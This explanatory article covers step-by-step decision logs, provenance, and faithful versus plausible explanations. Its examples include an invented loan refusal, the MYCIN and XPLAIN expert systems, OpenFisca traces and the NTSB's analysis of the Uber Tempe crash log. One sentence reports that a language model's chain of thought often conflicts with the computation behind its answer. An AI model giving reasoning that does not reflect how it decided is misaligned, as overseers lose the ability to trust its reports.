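# Step-by-step decision logs in automated decision systems

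## What a decision log records

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or an action. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public agencies use them to assess benefit claims, and self-driving cars use them to decide when to brake. Usually one component collects data, another derives figures from it, a statistical model uses some of those figures to make a prediction, and a rule or a person turns the prediction into an outcome. A decision log is a record of these steps for one decision, which the software writes as it runs. Its purpose is to help people work out, days or years later, why the decision came out as it did.

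*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) divides automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) with twelve steps between them. A decision log mostly covers one step, called "use", in which the system handles a case. A problem with a refused loan may have started years before the application arrived, when someone chose the training data. For the "use" step, the paper recommends keeping the inputs and outputs, time stamps, version numbers and any exceptional occurrences. It also insists on recording what actually happens, since daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

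### A refused loan in five step records

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 a month on existing debts, which is 45% of income. The lender requires a credit score of at least 600 if debt payments take up to 40% of income, and at least 640 if they take more. A statistical model gives the applicant a score of 612, so the system refuses the loan.

Real lenders use rules like this. Minnesota Housing's *Start Up* (2026), a table of lending conditions from the state's housing agency, sets a minimum credit score of 640 for veterans' and rural-development loans if the debt ratio is 45% or less, and 660 if it is above 45% and up to 50%. Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Matrix* (2026), from the company that buys mortgages from US lenders, raises the minimum score for most manually assessed loans when the ratio exceeds 36%.

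The log of the refusal has five entries, called step records. Each gives the time, the component that acted and its version, its input and output, and the earlier steps it used.

| Step | Time | Component and version | Inputs | Output | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | Application form 7 | Applicant's entries | Identity number (masked); income 3,000; debt payments 1,350 | none |
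| 2 | 10:14:03 | Credit-file query 3.0 | Identity number (masked) | 2 late payments; oldest account 3 years; 4 recent credit applications | 1 |
| 3 | 10:14:03 | Ratio calculator 2.1 | Income 3,000; debt payments 1,350 | Ratio 45% | 1 |
| 4 | 10:14:05 | Credit model 4.2 | The three figures from step 2 | Score 612 | 2 |
| 5 | 10:14:05 | Lending rule, revision 18 | Ratio 45%; score 612 | Required score 640; loan refused | 3, 4 |

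Most of these fields have counterparts in software that companies already run. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* documents the log format of an open-source program that other programs query for policy decisions, such as whether a user may open a file. Each entry includes an identifier for the decision, the revision of the policy in force, the input, the result and a timestamp, and it can also list the rules that evaluated successfully. If the operator removes a password or an identity number, the entry lists the missing fields. Operators can also have the program drop whole classes of decisions, or discard entries above a set number per second, which leaves no log entry for those decisions.

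### What the log settles and what it leaves open

A reader of the five entries can establish a good deal. Revision 18 of the rule applied. Its stricter branch determined the required score, because the ratio was above 40%, and the 45% came from figures on the applicant's own form. If the applicant really pays 1,050 a month, the true ratio is 35%, the lower threshold applies, and the refusal rests on a wrong entry in step 1. The reader can also try out other cases. Debt payments of 1,200 would give a ratio of exactly 40%, and then 612 would have been enough. (The model in this example does not use the debt payments, so the score would stay where it is.)

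Step 4 records three inputs, a version number and the output, 612, but not how the model weighed the inputs to reach that score. The applicant's four recent credit applications may have lowered the score by sixty points or not at all.

Adding more fields to a decision log would not capture a learned model's internal reasoning. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compares more than 25 existing log formats, finds none that covers the model, the rules, the connected systems and the human oversight together, and presents a new format that does. Even with that format, Solozobov claims full reconstruction only for systems that contain rules. For a purely learned model, the record covers only what surrounds the output.

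The lender can explain the decision little better than the applicant can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees and so has no single coefficient per input to report. The bank can fit a simpler model around the one case and report which input mattered most in that model, but such local approximations are unstable because a slight change in the input can yield a different explanation of the same prediction. The bank can also look for a change that would have reversed the decision, but this need not reflect how the model works internally. In the example, "With debt payments of 1,200 we would have approved the loan" is true and useful to the applicant, but it does not explain how the model arrived at 612.

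The log is also weak evidence that the process was sound. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logging systems keep enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the model was fit for its purpose. Model 4.2 will return 612 for the same inputs every time, even if the lender trained it on the wrong population.

### Log, provenance, stated reason and explanation

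People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. An event log lists what software did and when. The table above would still be an event log without its last column.

The last column adds provenance. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing" a thing. With these links, a reader can trace the refusal back to the 45% and then to the form, without reading entries the ratio didn't depend on. A fuller record would also name the people responsible, such as the team that approved revision 18. It would still lack their motives because, as Solozobov notes, the standard has no specific classes for the motivation behind an action.

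A stated reason is text that explains why a person or component took a step. US lenders must give applicants such reasons after a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If a lender combines a scoring model with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an accurate and lawful reason can still give the applicant very little information. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

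Some stated reasons contain even less. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, looked at 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text said why the item fell under the rule. (A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact count deserves some caution.)

An explanation is an account, written for a particular reader, of how the system reached its decision. European law gives people a right to one for certain automated decisions. An explanation may draw on the log, the provenance and the stated reasons, or on none of them. If it draws on none, it is a post-hoc explanation, written after the decision without a record from the time. It may be correct, but Brandes observes that a reader cannot tell a correct account written later from a rationalisation. Under a comparable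 rule, US courts review a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

### Measured values and self-written reasons

A reason stored in a decision log is not necessarily as reliable as the measured values next to it. Suppose the component in step 5 also writes "Refused because of irregular income" in a comment field. The log would correctly record that the component produced this sentence at 10:14:05, but the sentence would be false because no step examined how regular the income was.

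*Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes observed provenance, which a system collects by watching programs run, from disclosed provenance, which users or applications supply. An observing system captures only the events it is exposed to, often without their meaning, and may record connections that do not exist. Disclosed provenance is richer in meaning, but it depends on what the user or developer thought to include. The paper gives the example of a biology program that records every transformation of its data but has no reliable record of which version of the mathematics library the computer used. If the same analysis gives a different result a week later, the cause may be a detail that only the operating system observed.

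In the loan log, the times, versions, inputs and outputs are observed values if the surrounding software captures them. The comment about irregular income is disclosed, as is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this text often conflicts with the computation behind the answer.

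Checking a decision record's format does little to show whether its contents are true. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each with a single planted defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check caught every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all empty. Brandes built further checks that test more than whether fields are present, but a false record still passes them if it is complete and well formed. Detecting that it is false requires evidence from outside the record.

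### Faithful and plausible

Two properties of an explanation are easy to run together. In the definitions of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. The same distinction applies to a whole decision system. Here are two letters that the lender might send:

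> Your debt payments take 45% of your income. Above 40% we require a credit score of 640, and yours is 612.

> We require a credit score of 640 from every applicant, and yours is 612.

Only the first letter is faithful, though both are short, cite real figures from the log, and give an applicant no reason to doubt them. Revision 18 contains no general minimum credit score of 640, and an auditor can confirm this if the lender has kept the text of that revision. An applicant who believes the second letter will try to raise their credit score by 28 points, when lowering their monthly debt payments by 150 would have been enough.

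Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. Careful reading does not protect against this mistake, because readers who need the explanation do not understand the model and so can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

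An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it reflects how the model decided, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

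For step 5 of the loan, then, faithfulness is a matter of comparing a letter with a rule. For step 4 it is much harder. Suppose one account of the 612 blames the late payments and another blames the recent credit applications. Both inputs are in the log, so the log alone cannot decide between them. What it does supply is the version number and the inputs, and if the lender still has model 4.2, it can rerun the model with some of the inputs blanked out. Say the results are these:

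| Inputs left in | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 612 |
| Late payments only | 645 |
| Recent applications only | 680 |
| All except late payments | 620 |
| All except recent applications | 635 |

One common measure, sufficiency, is how closely the named input alone reproduces the result. Late payments alone come within 33 points of 612 and recent applications alone within 68, so the first account rates higher. Another measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the result moves when the named input is removed. Removing late payments moves the score by 8 points and removing recent applications moves it by 23, so the second account rates higher. The measures disagree because, in this made-up model, recent applications lower the score mostly in combination with a short credit history, and the two measures treat combinations differently.

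Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur in general for these two measures and a third. They conclude that anyone choosing a measure has to justify the choice by the setting, such as the purpose of a refusal notice. Jacovi and Goldberg had already asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. A claim that an explanation of the score is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it includes the test used and the result.

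### Who reads the log

A loan applicant needs to know what counted, whether the data were right, what would change the outcome and whom to ask for a review. The lender's engineers are looking for faults, so they want error messages, timings and the version number of the ratio calculator, which few applicants want. An auditor compares thousands of decisions with the rule they were supposed to follow, and needs some assurance that nobody has altered or removed entries. After a vehicle crash, an accident investigator needs the exact order of events and what the sensors registered in the seconds before it.

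The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, tells organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to adjust the detail and language of an explanation to its audience. It also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of how the organisation designed and governed the system, which matter more to an auditor. Logging everything serves these readers poorly. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording can bury the relevant entries under irrelevant ones, and that the log becomes a store of personal data that somebody can leak or misuse.

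## MYCIN and the replay of rules as explanation

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on severe bacterial infections. Physicians answered its questions about the patient, and it identified the organisms probably responsible and recommended drugs. It was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One rule, for example, identified an organism as probably *Neisseria* if it was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical. The designers wanted physicians to be able to question the advice, so MYCIN kept a record of the rules it used and printed them in English on request.

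### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN started from the question it had to answer and looked for rules that could answer it, a method called backward chaining. Shortliffe traces the first few steps in *Details of the Consultation System*. The top rule recommended treatment if some organism required it. To test that condition, MYCIN found a rule saying that organisms that cause significant disease require treatment. Under another rule, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule inferred where a sample came from, so the program asked the physician.

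MYCIN applied its rules through two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, which called each other. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions in order and rejected the rule as soon as one failed. If it lacked a value it needed, it called FINDOUT, which either asked the physician or had MONITOR try every rule that could supply the value. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asked first and tried rules only if the physician didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first.

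Along the way MYCIN built a tree of its goals, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call the history tree. Each entry holds a goal, any question asked, the rules tried and, for a rule that failed, the condition that stopped it. If testing a rule raised a new goal, that goal went underneath. Part of their example looks like this:

- Identity of organism 1: question 7; RULE009 failed, RULE003 succeeded
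  - Gram stain: question 11; no rules
  - Category (the family it belongs to): RULE037 succeeded
    - Caught in hospital or not: question 15; no rules

(RULE009 is the *Neisseria* rule. The published tree has it failing at the first condition, the gram stain, which must be a slip, because this organism was gram-negative. It was rod-shaped, so the second condition failed.)

### One exchange with WHY and HOW

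When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to move up the tree. In question 15 of the example, MYCIN asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. After the first WHY, it replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then printed RULE037 with its conditions sorted into known and unknown. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moved up another level and showed that RULE003 used the category to determine the organism's identity.

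The HOW command let the physician move down MYCIN's reasoning tree. MYCIN numbered the conditions it printed, so the physician could type HOW 1.3 to find out where "facultative" had come from. The reply named RULE027, which had given evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, produced "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

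After the consultation, the physician could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. When asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program replied that only RULE033 could have led to that identification and that this rule required a spherical organism. The loan log in the previous section couldn't support such an answer because it lists only the steps that ran.

However, the rule's number was not enough to identify it. RULE037 requires an aerobic organism in Shortliffe's chapter but a facultative one in the exchange above, where it also has a condition about hospitals. Someone reading an old printout that cited RULE037 would need to know which version had run, which is a good reason for the version field in a step record.

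### Adding up uncertain evidence

Few of these rules were certain, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). A rule contributed its own factor multiplied by the certainty of its weakest condition. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

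When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their contributions X and Y as

$$Z = X + Y(1 - X)$$

Suppose one rule contributes 0.6 and another 0.5. The combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule adds half of the 0.4 that remains between 0.6 and 1. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

The trace has enough detail for a reader to check this arithmetic. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, RULE003 raises the belief that the organism is *E. coli* from 0.55 to 0.74. The rule must have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 comes to 0.74. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe the theoretical and practical limitations of this way of weighing medical evidence, and find that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of them.

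### Why the trace was faithful

MYCIN stored one copy of each rule, which it both executed and translated into English to explain its reasoning. It translated a rule by filling in a short template for each function the rule contained. Because the rules drew on a library of only 60 basic functions, this worked for new rules too. The tree recorded which rules had run. As long as the translation was right, MYCIN could not cite a rule it had not used or misstate a condition it had tested.

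The obvious alternative was to write the explanations in advance. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that a programmer can change the code and forget to update the explanation, so that it no longer describes what the program does.

This guarantee covered only the rules. Scott and colleagues did not try to have MYCIN read the code of its rule interpreter, the part that decides which rule to try and when. Programmers instead built their own understanding of the interpreter into the explanation routines, so an explanation of why MYCIN never tried a rule could be wrong if they had misunderstood the interpreter. At first, MYCIN also chose drugs with ordinary program code and could not justify those choices the way it justified a diagnosis.

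The trace also did not describe how a physician thinks. Scott and colleagues say that such a system does not have to imitate human reasoning, as long as it uses similar knowledge to reach similar answers.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of the MYCIN researchers, found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that the explanations helped students little. One rule amounts to "don't prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight". MYCIN could print that rule but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

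Clancey found that the physicians, too, often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed. He concluded that experts skip the intermediate steps in their reasoning because these rarely change from one patient to the next. Omitting the steps did not harm MYCIN's advice, but they matter to someone who has to decide whether a rule fits an unusual case, such as a child for whom every other drug has failed.

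A second gap concerns strategy, the plan behind the order of the questions. In a rule that begins "if the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic", the age condition stops the program from asking about alcoholism in a child, though it looks like medical evidence. MYCIN treated both conditions alike, so it could not show the physician which one was evidence and which one controlled the questioning. When several rules served the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order someone had typed them in. RULE535 concerns alcoholism and RULE543 concerns steroids, so alcoholism would come up first if MYCIN tried both. Nobody had chosen this order, but a student might mistake it for good diagnostic practice.

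Clancey notes that the certainty factor in a causal rule combines how likely a disease is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, so a reader who sees 0.4 in the trace cannot separate the two.

To supply the missing reasons, Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, which lets organisms in. This is more instructive than the rule alone, but MYCIN had not reasoned about secretions when it made its diagnosis. Clancey doubted that it should reason this way, since many steps in the causal chain cannot be confirmed in a patient. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*,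 Clancey (1993) called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but do not prove it correct.

Another option was to put the causes into the rules the program reasons from. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) describe a prototype that does this and adjusts its explanations to the user. Its causal explanations are therefore based on rules it has actually used.

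### XPLAIN and the record of design

Swartout instead kept the reasoning that went into writing the program. He tested this approach on the Digitalis Advisor, which helped physicians set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The older version of this program produced a trace much like MYCIN's. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, one line read "I set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67." The lines around it accurately reported adding and removing items from internal lists, but they were useless to a physician.

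In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the older program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had relied on that fact when they wrote the program, but the code did not include it.

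XPLAIN writes the advice program itself and records how it did so. It draws on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contains medical facts, such as the fact that low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set the rhythm. The domain principles are general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that worsens one of the drug's dangerous effects.

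XPLAIN writes the program by starting from the goal "administer digitalis" and splitting it into smaller goals until only basic operations remain. At "anticipate toxicity", it picks the principle about dangerous effects and searches the model for conditions that fit. It finds low potassium and high calcium, produces a dose check for each, and stores the match between principle and facts. When a physician later asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN retrieves the match and prints the causal chain, followed by the dose reduction. If the physician then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

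XPLAIN's explanations are faithful in a way that Clancey's added justifications were not, because they cite the same medical facts that XPLAIN used to generate the code. Those facts can still be wrong. The explanations also can't justify the program's numerical weights, because XPLAIN's causal links don't include any and the developer types them in where needed. In one example, the program multiplies the dose by 0.8 for high calcium, and XPLAIN can explain why the dose is lowered but not why it is lowered by a fifth.

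Stating the reasons exposed a mistake in the original program. The principle covers only conditions whose effect adds to that of digitalis, and myxedema did not qualify. Swartout found in the medical literature that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys rather than making the patient more sensitive to the drug. The old trace had accurately recorded the program's step, but it could not reveal the medical misunderstanding behind that step.

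XPLAIN takes a lot of work to build because its builders have to write down the medical facts and methods in a form that software can turn into a program. Swartout considered working backwards from existing code instead, but he expected this to need nearly the same knowledge. He also expected it to leave several possible reasons for the same piece of code, so the stated reason would be a guess.

### Reconstructive explanation

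Swartout also suggested that a system might tell "white lies", as teachers do, by first describing a simpler, superseded version of its method. The newest Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose on a sliding scale as potassium fell, while an earlier version made a fixed reduction when potassium was below a threshold. A user could learn the threshold first and the sliding scale afterwards.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, treat explanation as a separate problem for the software to solve. They argue that existing explanations suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, because they are little more than traces of detailed steps. They say an effective explanation often has to "substantially reorganize the actual line of reasoning" and add information to support the result.

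There are good reasons to organize an explanation around the evidence for a diagnosis instead of replaying the consultation. A MYCIN consultation includes failed rules and questions that turn out not to matter, in an order that may reflect only the rule numbers. A physician deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs the evidence arranged so that it can be judged, which is how human experts present it when they write up a case.

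Whether a reconstructed account is accurate depends on what the software changes. The account can leave out dead ends and reorder the remaining steps and still correctly describe what produced the result. It becomes inaccurate if it presents support that the system never used as the system's reason. Suppose an expert system identifies an organism from its shape and gram stain, and the reconstructed account cites the patient's recent surgery, which is consistent with the same organism. A physician who discovers that there was no surgery would expect the conclusion to weaken, but rerunning the system without the surgery would give the same answer.

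A later paper, Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describes a tool that explains plans for machining metal parts without using the planner's trace. It constructs possible lines of reasoning that may justify whatever the user questions. That may be all a machinist needs to decide whether a plan is sound, but it could mislead an investigator trying to find out why the planner produced a bad plan, because the explanation could include a step the planner never took. A system can serve both users if it keeps the trace and labels the reconstructed account as an argument for the result.

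### Traces from coded legislation

Replaying rules works better as an explanation in tax and benefits than it did in medicine. A physician can reasonably ask why a rule about tetracycline is right, and repeating the rule doesn't answer that question. But when someone's housing benefit is lower than expected, the article of law that set the amount is the legal ground for that amount, whatever Parliament's motives were.

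OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in France, expresses tax and benefit law as formulas. On request, its web interface returns a trace that lists each calculated quantity with its value, the other quantities it depended on, and the rates or thresholds in force at the relevant date. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, ties the calculation more closely to the law because programmers write each piece of code next to the legal passage it implements. The log can then show which definition produced an intermediate value and where that definition appears in the annotated text. Much like HOW in MYCIN, this lets a reader work back from a final amount to the entries on a form. It does not show why the programmer chose one reading of an ambiguous passage over another.

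Citizens do not automatically receive a trace. A developer has to request it or switch it on, and the agency or website decides what to pass on. In France, people can ask an agency for the rules and operations behind an algorithmic decision about them, in intelligible form, but the law does not oblige the agency to send a software trace. A trace may also describe different software from the program that made the decision. French public websites have used OpenFisca to estimate people's benefits, while the family-benefits agency calculates the actual payments with its own system. If the two programs differ, even a complete and correct trace of the estimate may not explain the payment.

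## The Tempe crash and recorders for vehicles and robots

MYCIN could print the rules behind its advice because people had written those rules down. A self-driving car relies mostly on measurements and predictions. It estimates distances, labels the objects around it, predicts where they are likely to go, and adjusts its speed and steering. When such a car hits someone, investigators need a log that separates these steps to tell whether the car failed to detect the person, mislabelled them, or braked too late.

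On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's log. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each label the software gave the woman and each path it predicted for her.

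### How the software predicted movement

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which drove on routes Uber had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on this label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already found it) to predict its possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or steered away.

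The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. If the object was a person walking across the road, the software no longer used the evidence that she was moving sideways.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators built the timeline from a playback of sensor and vehicle data that Uber prepared at their request. The car was in the right-hand lane, and "next lane" in the table means the one to its left.

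| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | |
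| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

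At 2.6 seconds the label changed to bicycle. The software could no longer use the woman's earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later, with the label unchanged, it used a goal and a very short history to predict that she would travel along the next lane. The software had made the same two predictions at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, when the label was vehicle. All this time she was walking across the road towards the car's lane, and the software never predicted that she would continue.

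By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", so it again treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking in. That plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later. The software changed the label back to bicycle and this time assigned her a path in the car's lane. It therefore recognised an imminent collision, although apparently with a bicycle travelling along the lane and not with a person crossing it.

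The car still didn't brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking of more than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, which the NTSB calls "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over, though she got no alert. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software chose the alert and gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

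The logged speeds give a rough idea of how much the braking limits mattered. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and could not have stopped within the limits, since building up from no braking to the maximum allowed would alone have taken 1.4 seconds. With 2.5 seconds left, it was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit, ignoring any delay in the brakes. A correct prediction at that point would therefore probably have been early enough.

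### What investigators could not learn from the log

The log supplied the detection times, the labels, the predicted paths, and the actions the software planned and carried out. Volvo's factory-fitted control modules had separately recorded the car's motion for 8 to 15 seconds around the crash, and their data agreed with the log's motion data. The Volvo data did not cover the labels or predictions, so investigators depended on Uber's system and playback for those. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an engineer who searched only for error messages would have found none.

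The log shows that the predicted path became static when the label changed. To learn that this happened because a new label cancelled the tracking history, investigators needed a description of how the software worked.

The investigation's best-known finding, that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", could not have come from this log either. The label "pedestrian" never appears in the log, but it would also be missing if a system that handled jaywalkers well had mistaken this one for something else.

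According to the NTSB, the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed if the label "pedestrian" persisted. The design gap therefore explains why the software predicted such a path poorly. It explains less well why the label was wrong, although the NTSB attributes both errors to the absence of a crosswalk. The published log records each label but not which features of the lidar data led to it, much as the loan log records the score of 612 but not how the model weighed its inputs.

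Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 mph for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. The slowdown looks like a first reaction to the pedestrian, and a reader can tell that it wasn't only if the log links each action to the plan behind it. Investigators could not determine whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel, because a slight communication delay left the order unclear in the data.

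A summary of an accurate log can still be wrong. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the earlier factual report on the software, says the system "initially classified her as an other object", but its table shows that the radar had labelled the pedestrian a vehicle 0.4 seconds earlier. The final report omits the quoted sentence.

Uber told investigators that it used action suppression because it worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car swerve or brake violently. This reason is plausible, and many engineers would share the worry, but the log of one crash is not enough to confirm or refute it.

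Evidence about the operator came mostly from video. A camera facing into the car showed that she looked down towards the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip. The forward-facing video was a less reliable guide to what she could have seen. The pedestrian appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the recording. Judging the operator from that video alone would therefore underestimate how much time she had.

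The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation tends to produce among the contributing factors. The car's log covers none of these factors, which belong to staffing and design decisions made before the car set out. Cobbe and colleagues would have an organisation record those decisions separately.

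After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed action suppression. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

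The rerun is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash, but weaker evidence about which fault mattered most, because the new version contained other changes. Keeping the history would improve the predicted path, but it would not obviously correct the label. Uber would have had to run the old version with one change at a time to separate the causes. The rerun also required the raw sensor data, which a log of labels and actions would not have preserved.

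### From flight recorders to an ethical black box

Uber's car carried this much recording equipment partly because its developers reviewed the recordings to improve the system. Makers of finished products may have less reason to keep such data, and robots have no equivalent of the recorder that every airliner carries. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed one in 2017, which they called an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be irresponsible to use a robot around people without a recorder, not because the box records ethical reasoning.

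In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. Their model is the flight recorder, which became standard on larger aircraft from 1958 and at first stored mainly navigation data and the pilots' control movements. Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 values, including the state of the aircraft's components and the heading, speed and altitude that the crew selected on the autopilot. Investigators can therefore compare the crew's autopilot settings with what the aircraft did.

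The draft standard has three types of record:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and the person responsible for the robot.
- One "data data" record states how many operational records the box holds and gives the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining "robot data" records contain what happened: motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions.

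Each record has a date and time from the box's clock. The robot data records also have a field for the robot's own clock, in case the two differ. An investigator will need to know about any difference to decide whether a user said "halt" before or after an arm moved.

When the storage is full, the box overwrites the oldest robot data record. A box with room for 10,000 records that wrote one every two seconds would hold the last five and a half hours. This is enough if somebody notices the accident and switches the robot off. If a care-home resident reports a fall the next morning and the robot has been running all night, the records of the fall will have been overwritten. The draft has no trigger to lock the records after an impact.

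The suggested recording rates would also be too slow for an accident like the one in Tempe. The draft's suggested default is to record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten, or less often. The Tempe sequence, from first detection to impact, would have fitted between two camera images and produced two or three sensor records. The default may suit most social robots, which move much more slowly than a car, but it would miss a brief error in labelling.

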